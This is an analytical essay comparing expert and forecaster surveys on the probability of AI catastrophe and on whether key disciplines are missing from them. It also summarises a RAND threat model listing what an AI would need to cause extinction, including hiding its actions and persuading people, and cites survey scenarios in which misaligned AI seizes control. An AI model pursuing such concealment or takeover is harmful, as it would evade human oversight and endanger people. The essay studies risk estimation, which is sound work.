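The sharpest contrast on catastrophe itself was between AI specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The specialists' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, about six times the superforecasters' 2.13%. For extinction by AI, the specialists' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

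The tournament's specialists as a whole, who included experts on nuclear and biological risk, also gave higher figures than superforecasters for disasters from any cause. But the gaps were smaller, with the specialists' figures about twice as high for a catastrophe and six times as high for extinction. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about AI than about other dangers. The pooled figures can't show, however, whether nuclear specialists rate the risk from AI as AI specialists do or as superforecasters do.

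Forecasts also varied enormously between individuals, which the medians don't show. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts of extinction by AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Because superforecasters are not a field, the tournament compares people who study AI risk with people who are good at forecasting, regardless of either group's academic discipline.

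### Four groups recruited in four ways

Müller and Bostrom made an early comparison in 2012 and 2013. They asked about machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) that might associate the survey with one camp. Respondents estimated when such machines would arrive and how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years. Then, assuming the machines will exist, respondents divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

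| Group | Response rate | Even chance of such machines by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | "On balance bad" (mean) | "Extremely bad" (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 13% | 8% |
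| All responses | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 13% | 18% |

The groups roughly agreed on when the machines would arrive and on the chance of a moderately bad outcome. But people from the conferences gave the worst outcome two to four times the probability that the other two groups did.

Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. The labels fit badly, because they also write that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences do technical work. The philosophy conference was mostly theoretical, but its participants were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily, and they still gave the worst outcome an 18% probability. The clear link between the two conference groups is that both had attended events Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so the survey cannot separate the effect of people's work from the effect of how they were recruited.

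The overall figure of 18% also depends on who replied, because people from the AGI conferences were overrepresented. Weighting each group's mean by the number of people invited from that group would give an overall mean of about 12%.

Some people refused because they rejected the premise. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether such people differed from those who answered, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors and urged them by email to answer. Three did. The dates they predicted did not suggest that non-respondents expected the machines later, but three answers are too few to establish much. The check also covered only dates, not the chance of an existential catastrophe.

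### Four kinds of expert on one panel

The monthly LEAP panel allows a better comparison between fields because its organisers looked for prominent people in every group. Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts from its first three surveys by 76 computer scientists, 68 economists, 76 people in industry and 119 policy experts. Those surveys covered subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and driverless taxis, but not catastrophe.

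They compared every pair of groups on every forecast that clearly measured faster or slower AI progress, for 408 comparisons in total. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the answers from two groups together and checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher than chance would explain. Only 32 comparisons, or 7.8%, were significant at the 5% level. If no groups differed, about 20 would still have been significant by chance. The actual number is somewhat higher, but the excess may mean little because the same people answered many of the questions, so the tests were not independent.

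Murphy and colleagues conclude that the groups largely expect the same future, which counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are enthusiastic about it. But the tests could easily have missed moderate differences. With 76 computer scientists and 68 economists, a difference is statistically significant only if a randomly chosen member of one group gives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the other at least about 60% of the time. Some of the surveys had fewer respondents.

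Experts and superforecasters differed more often. Superforecasters expected significantly less progress in 26% of the forecasts, and more in 4%. For example, the median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of new drug sales in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

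### Splitting disagreement into two parts

Comparing group averages does not show how much of the total disagreement comes from differences between the groups. For that, analysts use the variance, which is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. With groups of equal size, the total variance is the sum of two parts:

total variance = variance of the group means + average variance within the groups

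If the groups differ in size, each counts in proportion to its members.

Suppose three computer scientists put the risk of a catastrophe at 1%, 5% and 18%, and three economists put it at 1%, 3% and 8%. The group means are 8% and 4%, and the overall mean is 6%. Each group mean is two points from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 4. The variances within the groups are 52.7 and 8.7, which average 30.7. The total variance is therefore 34.7, and the difference between the fields accounts for only 12% of it. The computer scientists' mean is twice the economists', but knowing someone's field would hardly help to predict that person's answer.

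For Müller and Bostrom's question about the worst outcome, the variance between the four groups was about 53. Their paper gives no measure of the spread within groups for that question. If the standard deviation within each group was 20 points (a variance of 400), differences between groups accounted for about 12% of the disagreement here too, even though the highest group mean was about four times the lowest.

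Murphy and colleagues separate experts' own uncertainty from disagreement among experts. Their figure for disagreement includes differences between two economists in the same department, so it does not measure how much fields differ.

### Economists and AI professionals on the economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared professions in more depth in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked about growth, employment and inequality in the United States, but not about the probability of a catastrophe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered a survey that took eight hours on average. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, received 147 completed surveys (a 3% response rate) and excluded 26 people who did not meet their criteria.

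When respondents forecast growth without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, the groups hardly differed, with medians of 2.4% or 2.5% for annual growth in the late 2020s. Their forecasts differed more when they had to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median forecast for annual growth in 2045–2049 under that assumption, and the range of the middle half of answers. LEAP put a shorter version of the survey to its own panel in February 2026, with similar results.

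| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% (3.0% to 4.5%) | 4.0% (3.1% to 5.6%) |
| AI industry and policy | 5.3% (3.1% to 10.0%) | 6.0% (3.7% to 11.1%) |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 5.5% (3.8% to 10.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% (2.6% to 5.0%) | 3.4% (2.5% to 5.1%) |
| The public | 4.5% (3.1% to 7.0%) | 5.0% (3.5% to 7.8%) |

In both samples, economists expected a smaller boom than people who work on AI. The lowest quarter of forecasts from AI professionals was close to the lowest quarter from economists, and most of the difference came from a minority who expected growth of 10% or more. So fields may agree on ordinary questions, such as those in LEAP's first surveys, and still disagree about what extremely capable AI would do. Questions about catastrophe concern extremely capable AI, so LEAP's early agreement may not extend to them.

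Even here, most of the disagreement was within professions. Karger and colleagues state this as one of their main findings, although their formal split of the variance does not use profession as a category. Their published standard deviations allow a rough estimate. For growth in 2045–2049, without any assumption about AI progress, these were 2.17 points for economists, 2.29 for AI professionals and 2.24 for both together. Squaring these gives the variances, and subtracting the average variance within the two groups from the combined variance leaves about 2% of the total for differences between professions. That total also includes each person's own uncertainty, so professions would account for a larger share of the disagreement alone, but still under a tenth.

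The formal split separates economists' disagreement about how fast AI will advance from their disagreement about what it will do to the economy. For growth in the late 2020s, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress made up 16% of the total variance, and disagreement about how likely each level was made up 0.3%. Almost all the rest came from the economists' own uncertainty. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 16% may come from respondents who imagined different AI systems when they read the same description. The sceptical and concerned groups who debated AI risk in 2023 also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do by 2100 than about the consequences.

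### People who work on AI safety

The highest figures come from people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. Three surveys have asked such people for probabilities.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question did not name AI as the cause, although most of the discussion at the event was about AI.

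In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. At about the same time, Clarke and colleagues surveyed an overlapping group of 135 people, of whom 75 replied.

| Survey | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
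| Summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| Bensinger | A drastically less valuable future because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | 40% |
| Bensinger | The same loss because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% |
| Clarke and colleagues | An existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have avoided | 10% | 23% |
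| Clarke and colleagues | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% |

None of these questions uses the same wording as AI Impacts, so comparisons with the AI authors' median of 5% are rough. Safety specialists' medians appear to be two to six times as high.

Clarke and colleagues asked about a broader set of disasters than Bensinger did, including deliberate misuse of AI, so their figures should have been higher, but they were much lower. One possible reason is that more of Bensinger's respondents worked at MIRI. Five of the 27 people who told him their employer worked there, compared with one of 43 in the other survey, and MIRI staff gave a median of 70% for AI systems not doing what people intended. But when Bensinger removed MIRI staff and everyone who had named no employer, the median fell only from 30% to 26%.

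The answer format may matter more. Bensinger let people write any probability, whereas Clarke and colleagues offered a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which can make low answers look normal. Some of Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high. If two surveys of much the same people can give medians of 10% and 30%, a gap of that size between two professions could easily come from the questions.

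Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know how specialists thought a catastrophe would happen. They told respondents to assume that one had occurred because of AI, and to divide 100% among five scenarios and "other". In three of the five, powerful AI systems with the wrong goals take control of the future. The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Respondents disagreed strongly about which scenarios were likely. Most (77%) gave at least one scenario 5% or less, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

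### Why specialists give higher figures

The simplest explanation is that specialists know more. After years of studying AI systems, they may see dangers that an economist or a vision researcher has never considered. AI Impacts respondents who had thought more about the subject had a higher median answer, which fits this explanation, but Field found only a weak link between familiarity with AI safety ideas and worry about catastrophe.

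The 2023 debates provide some evidence against this explanation, because the sceptics' median forecast hardly moved after about 80 hours of study and argument. If learning the arguments were enough to produce high estimates, it should have moved further. Years of practical work might still teach experts something that 80 hours of reading and discussion do not, but the tournament's experts were no more accurate than superforecasters on near-term questions.

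A second explanation is that people who are already worried are more likely to go into safety research. Suppose that 47% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, as in the basic AI Impacts question, and that one in ten of them goes into safety research, compared with one in fifty of the rest. Out of 10,000 researchers, 470 worried people and 106 others would become safety specialists. About 82% of the specialists would then put the risk at 10% or more, even if the work had not changed anyone's estimate.

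People worried about AI risk may also be more willing to take part in surveys. About 14% of the experts LEAP invited had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues deliberately defined these ties broadly, counting anyone working on AI safety or existential risk. When they reduced this group's weight to match its share of the invitations, the results hardly changed. That is reassuring about forecasts of electricity use and drug sales, but it would be less so for forecasts of catastrophe, where the group is more likely to differ from other experts.

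Selection doesn't make the specialists wrong, because the effect includes researchers who changed careers after good evidence convinced them that the risk was high, as well as those who were anxious before reading anything.

The third explanation is that specialists share their reasoning and hear one another's estimates. One researcher criticised the summit survey for this reason, arguing that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, pointed them to memos by leading supporters of those ideas and then polled them. The organisers conceded part of this but thought that many attendees had answered before reading the memos. The gap between employers in Bensinger's survey also fits. The median was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff, who presumably knew much of the same research. But people with different views may have chosen different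 employers, and there were very few respondents.

Shared reasoning, even if sound, reduces how much each extra respondent adds to a survey. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* answers is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With 59 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent answers. Nobody knows the correlation for AI risk, but even a modest one would make a large survey of one community little more informative than a small one.

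Still, the community is less uniform than this explanation might suggest. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a drastically worse future because of unsolved technical safety problems. On the closest question in the survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations put the chance above 10%. Clarke and colleagues also found that specialists disagreed about scenarios. Many independent arguments may lead to the same conclusion, or people may have accepted the conclusion first and found different reasons for it later.

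### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ on when a person's estimate rises, so researchers could test them by following applicants to AI safety training programmes. They could ask applicants for a probability before the programme, admit borderline applicants at random, and ask both the accepted and the rejected again a few years later. If applicants already gave 25% before the programme, selection would account for most of the gap. If estimates rose only among those accepted, the training or the work that followed would have raised them.

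That experiment would not show whether people had learned something true or had absorbed their colleagues' opinions. A further test could have some participants study the same material inside a safety organisation and others in a university department where few people worry about AI. Similar changes in both places would suggest that people had learned something true, while a rise in concern only among those with worried colleagues would suggest that they had absorbed their colleagues' opinions. People who had learned something true should also become better at forecasting nearer events, such as the results of safety tests on new AI systems.

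The Forecasting Research Institute could make an easier comparison with data it already collects. LEAP records its experts' fields and their ties to effective altruism, and it has asked them to forecast both catastrophe and events in the next few years. The institute could compare experts with and without these ties who work in the same field and have been equally accurate so far. If those with ties still gave much higher probabilities of catastrophe, differences in near-term forecasting skill could not explain the gap, but selection and shared reasoning still could.

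## The argument that relevant disciplines are missing

Researchers can compare only the fields that took part in a survey, and several critics think the absence of other fields is the bigger problem. A catastrophe requires a chain of events: an AI system gains a dangerous capability, someone misuses the system or it fails, efforts to contain the damage fall short, and a great many people die. AI researchers know the first of these events best. The rest depend on laboratories, police forces, hospitals, governments and food supplies, which other experts study. On this argument, AI researchers are qualified to answer only part of the question, and inviting more of them doesn't help because they all lack the same knowledge.

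Grace and colleagues make only a modest claim for their respondents. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they call AI experts' predictions "one important piece of the puzzle" and cite the experts' familiarity with the technology and its past progress. That familiarity is a good reason to ask them when a capability might arrive, but a poor reason to ask how an epidemic would unfold.

### One chain, link by link

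Suppose a group uses AI to engineer a pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each assumes that all the earlier events have happened.

| Event | Fields that study it | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can give a small group expert help in designing a pathogen | AI research, safety testing | 60% |
| A group that wants mass death gets access to the system and tries | Terrorism studies, criminology | 30% |
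| The group makes a working pathogen and releases it | Microbiology, laboratory security | 10% |
| The pathogen spreads worldwide despite public health measures | Epidemiology, public health, law | 20% |
| It kills more than a tenth of humanity | Medicine, disaster research, the history of epidemics | 5% |

The chance of the whole chain is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, which is 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600.

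No link can exceed 100%, which limits how far any one field can raise the total. If AI researchers became certain that the first event would happen, the total would rise only to 0.03%, whereas certainty among medical and disaster researchers about the last event would raise it twentyfold, to 0.36%. There is no such limit on lowering the total. If AI researchers cut the first link to 0.6%, the total would fall a hundredfold. Their judgement therefore matters most while the capability is in doubt, and once the capability is likely, most of the remaining uncertainty lies in other fields.

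However, the chain has weaknesses as an argument because its links are not really separate. An AI system able to design a pathogen might also help the group make it, hide from the police and plan the release, and it might help others develop a vaccine. An epidemiologist who reasons only from past epidemics could be wrong about the later links, and would need to know something about AI to do better. The problem is worse if humans lose control of an AI system, because the system itself might work on every link.

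A low probability for one chain of events also does not make the overall risk low, since there may be many such chains. It is also easy to get a low probability by splitting a scenario into more steps. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give a probability of about 0.1%, whatever the scenario.

The Delphi study comes closest of the expert studies to separating the links. Saeri and colleagues distinguish dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, from weapons and cyberattacks, in which a human deliberately uses AI. But their experts estimated the final damage directly for each category. A computer security engineer and a virologist could both have answered 20% for weapons, and the data would not show that one was unsure about the AI and the other about the epidemic.

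### What the critics say is missing

Margaret Mitchell made the narrowest complaint, telling Scientific American that the AI Impacts survey still left out the top two conferences on AI and ethics, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). People who publish there study what happens when organisations use AI systems, so they know something about the second link that a designer of algorithms may not.

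The omission is easy to fix, and Pew's list did include conferences of this kind, but adding them would hardly change the headline figure. If people from these conferences had made up 5% of the AI Impacts pool and had all put the risk of an extinction-level outcome at zero, the mean would have fallen from 16.2% to 15.4%, and the median would probably have stayed at 5%. Including them might change the survey's results on priorities more than its probability estimates, but it would still not bring in epidemiologists.

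O'Donovan and colleagues cite Donald MacKenzie for a finding in the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They think their University College London survey supports a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment". They urge policymakers and journalists to listen to a wider range of researchers than the few prominent ones.

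Their survey is weak evidence for this idea. It compares AI researchers only with the British public and leaves out people one step away, such as investors or scientists in neighbouring fields. It also hardly measures certainty. When asked whether companies may train AI on publicly available text and images, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. On this measure the researchers, who are closest to AI, were more certain, though the question concerns policy more than technology.

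If MacKenzie is right, the pattern is also partly an argument against inviting other disciplines. A lawyer or an epidemiologist who follows AI through the news and uses a chatbot at work is arguably one step removed from the technology, and so might be too sure either that it is harmless or that it is deadly.

The broadest criticism comes from Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, who were then working at the Oxford and Cambridge centres that study threats to humanity's survival. They argue that analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels of this research and that it neglects what other fields already know about risk. In particular, it concentrates on hazards, such as a pathogen or an AI system. Researchers on disasters and climate change treat the hazard as only one of four parts of a risk:

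- the hazard, such as a cyberattack on a power grid
- exposure, such as the number of people who depend on the grid
- vulnerability, such as hospitals without generators
- response, such as what the government does next, which can make matters worse

Cremer and Kemp give the example of volcanoes. Books on existential risk discuss super-eruptions, but a smaller eruption could also be catastrophic if it damaged fragile infrastructure and set off a chain of failures. By the same reasoning, a survey question about "AI advances causing" extinction leaves respondents to combine all four parts themselves, although most AI authors have studied only the hazard.

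Disaster research might also contradict what AI researchers assume about the later links. Cremer and Kemp cite work showing that mass panic is a myth but panic among elites is real. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. These findings suggest that ordinary people would cope better than films portray, which lowers the risk, but that governments could make things worse. Adding disaster researchers to a survey would therefore not necessarily lower its estimates.

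Cremer and Kemp criticise the use of AI surveys only briefly. They object that the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers AI the largest source of existential risk over the next century, relies for his estimate on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider questionable evidence. Their wider complaint about philosophers does not fit the people who answer such surveys, who are mostly technical, but it applies much better to some of the people who write the questions. Nick Bostrom, for example, whose definition of existential risk they criticise at length, helped to run two of the earliest surveys.

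Academics who attended a workshop in May 2023 wrote in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field still lacked the diversity of methods and perspectives it needs. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that reducing the risks of AI will need "expertise from many directions". Neither claim is about surveys, and expertise in preventing a disaster is different from expertise in estimating its probability.

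#### Does diversity make a group more accurate?

Cremer and Kemp give a reason to expect better estimates from a more varied group. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argue that a diverse group can solve problems more accurately than a uniform one even if its members are individually less accurate. For averages of numerical estimates, a simple identity shows how this can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their answers

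Suppose AI researchers put a risk at 16% and another field puts it at 2%, for an average of 9%. If the true value is 8%, the first estimate is 8 points too high and the second 6 points too low, but the average is off by only 1 point. If the true value is 1%, the average is off by 8 points and the second field by only 1. The squared error of the average is never larger than the mean of the fields' squared errors, but it can be much larger than that of the most accurate field. Nobody knows which field is most accurate about a catastrophe that has never happened, which is a good reason to include several, though their average may still be far from the truth.

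### Whether other specialists would do better

The most common reply is that people outside AI may not know what AI can do. A poll by the journal Nature gives this some support. Of the 1,907 scientists who answered, 34% never use AI models in their research and 51% use them at least weekly, according to BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026). Use is only a rough measure of knowledge, since someone can know a lot about AI without using it at work, or use it daily and know little about its dangers. Still, a sizeable minority of scientists probably have little direct experience of current systems, which change quickly.

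Researchers can partly solve this problem by briefing respondents. If a questionnaire specifies what a hypothetical AI system can do, a microbiologist doesn't have to judge whether such a system will exist. Respondents from every field might benefit from a briefing, since even specialists may misjudge the pace of AI, as the tournament's forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad showed.

The Nature poll also casts doubt on the idea that including the missing disciplines would make survey results less pessimistic. Almost 48% of the scientists felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive, while in the University College London survey only 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The two surveys asked different questions two years apart, and the Nature poll was largely about the use of AI in research, so neither shows what scientists outside AI think about catastrophic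 risk.

A second reply is that knowing a subject does not make someone a good forecaster. In the 2022 tournament, experts did no better than superforecasters on questions that had answers by mid-2025. If working on AI for years did not improve people's forecasts about it, the same may be true of working on epidemics. But this is an equally good argument against relying on AI authors. Specialists can also supply facts that forecasters need. A virologist may not be able to say whether a deadly pandemic has a 1% or a 3% chance, but may know that a certain way of making a virus almost never works, and even skilled forecasters will do worse without that fact.

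The best evidence against the critics is that measured differences between fields have been small. On LEAP's early questions, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts mostly gave similar forecasts. Disagreement within a field can also be extreme. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the opposite estimates of Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, who are both computer scientists. Adding another field would probably add both pessimists and optimists.

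But LEAP's early questions were not about catastrophe, and economists and AI professionals disagreed about how extremely capable AI would affect growth. No survey has published separate estimates of AI catastrophe from epidemiologists, lawyers or disaster researchers. So the evidence makes a very large difference between fields less likely, but it does not rule out a moderate one on catastrophic risk.

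### How far an absent field could move the result

Critics and defenders can at least calculate how far a missing field could move the median. They can use the same worst-case calculation as for unfinished questionnaires, with the absent field in place of the people who dropped out. If that field should make up 20% of the pool, then whatever its members would answer, the true median must lie between the answers 37.5% and 62.5% of the way up the current responses, ranked from lowest to highest.

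On AI Impacts' basic extinction-level question, the current median is 5%, so the lower of these two answers is between 0% and 5%. The upper one is between 10% and 24%. It is at least 10% because 47% of respondents gave at least that much, and at most 24% because the middle half of the answers spans 19 points and includes the median.

The median is easier to raise than these limits suggest. Few answers lie between 5% and 10%, so worried experts from a missing discipline would need to make up only about 6% of the pool to double the median from 5% to 10%.

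Adding a field changes the mean by the field's share of the combined pool multiplied by the difference between its mean and the AI authors' mean. If a field with 20% of the pool had a mean of 2%, against 16.2% for the AI authors, the combined mean would be 0.8 × 16.2 + 0.2 × 2, or 13.4%. The table shows the results for other shares, and for absent fields whose members are more worried than AI authors.

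| Absent fields' share of the pool | Where the true median must lie among the current answers | Combined mean if the absent fields average 2% | Combined mean if they average 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% to 56% of the way up | 14.8% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% of the way up | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| 50% | Anywhere | 9.1% | 23.1% |

One missing field therefore matters less than the critics' language implies. Even if every member of that field answered zero, including them would not reduce the mean of 16.2% to a negligible figure. The greater risk is that many fields are missing at once. If epidemiologists, lawyers, historians, nuclear strategists and disaster researchers together should make up half of the pool, the current answers no longer limit what the median could be.

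A census of researchers could not determine what share of the pool each field should have. In the invented pandemic chain, AI research informs one of the five links. If AI researchers made up a fifth of the pool on that basis, and everyone else averaged 2%, the combined mean would be 4.8%. Someone who thinks AI is what makes this danger new could reasonably make AI researchers half of the pool or more, which would raise the mean to at least 9.1% with the same answers.

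### Quotas, weights and separate questions

One remedy is to set a quota for each field, as LEAP and the 2022 tournament did for broader groups. Quotas guarantee that a field is present, but each one must be large enough to give a stable result. AI authors' answers to the extinction-level questions have a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. If answers in other fields vary as much, surveying 30 people would estimate a field's mean to within about 9 points with 95% confidence, and getting within 5 points would take about 100 people. Ten fields would then require about 1,000 experts, three times as many as LEAP began with. Whoever sets the quotas must also decide how much weight to give each field.

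Weighting is easier, because researchers can apply it after the survey by counting some answers more heavily. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, however, only nine of the 170 responses came from people in "other" disciplines, including any lawyers, economists, historians and sociologists. To make up 20% of the total, each of these responses would need about four and a half times the weight of any other, so one unusual answer could noticeably change the result. Weighting also cannot add the views of a field with no respondents. Most of the other surveys did not record disciplines, so their results cannot be weighted this way.

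Surveys could make better use of specialists by asking each field only about its own link in the causal chain. AI researchers would estimate when a system could help design a pathogen, microbiologists would estimate whether a group with that help could make one, and epidemiologists would estimate how far a described pathogen would spread. Nobody would have to guess outside their subject, and the results would show which link causes the most disagreement.

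But errors grow when researchers multiply the answers. If each of five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 12. If all five errors run in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 243. The method also covers only the chains of events its designers thought of. When Clarke and colleagues asked safety specialists to divide the risk among five scenarios, "other" received the highest median. The separate questions would therefore be more useful for finding weak points in a known route to disaster than for estimating the total risk.

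### Polling whole universities

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to survey many disciplines at once. In June 2023, 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries. Nearly everyone received a short email from a colleague at their institution, with a link to a survey that took ten seconds. Respondents chose one of five options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, for the statement that science has shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19.

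The response rate was 33.9%, more than twice what AI Impacts achieved in 2023 with payments of $50. Vickers and colleagues attribute this to the short survey and the invitation from inside the institution. The method could therefore reduce non-response as well as broaden the pool.

Overall, 93.2% of respondents agreed with the statement about the cause of COVID-19, as did 93.5% of physicists, who have no special knowledge of viruses. The cause was settled and widely publicised, so people in any field could have learned it from the same newspapers. The risk of AI catastrophe is not settled, so this result does not imply that fields will also agree about it.

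The study also illustrates two problems from earlier surveys, nonresponse bias and ambiguous wording. Agreement was 95.2% when the reminder went out, and the final figure implies that only about 89% of those who answered afterwards agreed. People who need a reminder may resemble those who never reply, in which case even a response rate of a third would leave some bias. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed at first. When Vickers and colleagues later replaced the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" with a plainer Spanish wording, more than 99% of those who replied agreed. In an early trial, Coda Story reports, Vickers asked colleagues whether grass is green, expecting a consensus, but they argued about what colour is. A single statement about whether AI "could cause a catastrophe" is open to similar disputes over meaning.

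Vickers and colleagues say a broad pool of experts makes more sense the more "hybridized" a question is, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for questions that need evidence from more than one field. AI catastrophe is plainly such a question. Vickers and colleagues also warn that a pool of narrow specialists may be small, self-selected and prone to echo each other, which is similar to what critics say about AI safety specialists.

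However, the 2023 sample would have been an odd choice for a survey about AI. It covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, but left out computer scientists, psychologists and other social scientists, as well as everyone in industry, where much of the leading AI work takes place. Adding the missing departments would be straightforward, but each field's influence on the results would still depend on how many staff universities employ in it, not on how much its researchers know about any link in the chain. To correct for this, the survey's researchers would need to report each field separately or weight the results.

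The network has since grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 researchers, according to Linköping University (2025), which said that the organisers were still looking for permanent funding. It now operates as C-SCOPE. C-SCOPE's *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation* reports that more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the phase from 2024 to 2027. The network does not appear to have run a survey on AI by December 2026. If a third of the 50,000 researchers replied to one, it would collect almost 17,000 answers, several times as many as any survey of AI researchers has collected.

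### Studying the means of harm

A team at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, assessed the extinction risk from AI without a survey. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). The team doubted that probability forecasts were useful for policy. It started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. The team considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

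The team considered three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

- **Nuclear war** would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely spread, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.
- **Engineered pathogens** could plausibly do so. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
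- **Climate change** from carbon dioxide would leave somewhere to live. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would not.

To cause extinction, an AI would also need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to continue without human support once society began to collapse. The team judged extinction very hard to cause but not impossible, and thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

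This kind of analysis checks a disaster scenario against physical facts, which critics find missing from surveys. Tim van Erven was asking for something similar when he complained that the AI Impacts survey never specified how extinction would happen. Spelling out the steps lets readers dispute each one, such as the claim about farmland, which they can't do with an unexplained estimate of 5%.

But the RAND analysis does not replace a survey. It gives no probability, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the AI authors' estimates. It covers only complete extinction, while the AI Impacts questions include a permanent loss of human power. It also gives little reason to worry less about the death of a tenth of humanity, since Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by AI "cataclysmic". The team examined three known threats, largely one at a time. A very capable system might combine them or find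 a fourth, and AI researchers' knowledge would again matter in judging whether it could.

The team also had only three members, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. By the standards of the missing-disciplines argument, this is a narrower group than LEAP's panel, since all three come from technical fields. They drew on other fields by studying pathogens, warheads and gases rather than by recruiting a member from each discipline. That works when the relevant facts are in print, but it is riskier when people learn them only by running a laboratory or managing an emergency.

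A larger effort could bring experts from different disciplines together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this for global warming, and Geden (2025) argues that part of its value comes from discussions that help hundreds of scientists reach a shared understanding across disciplines. On a similar panel for AI, an epidemiologist could correct an AI researcher's assumptions about quarantine, and the AI researcher could explain why past outbreaks may be a poor guide. Such a panel would take longer than a survey and lose some of the independence that makes an average of separate opinions useful. It would also have far less evidence to assess than the IPCC does, because the planet has already warmed but no AI catastrophe has happened.
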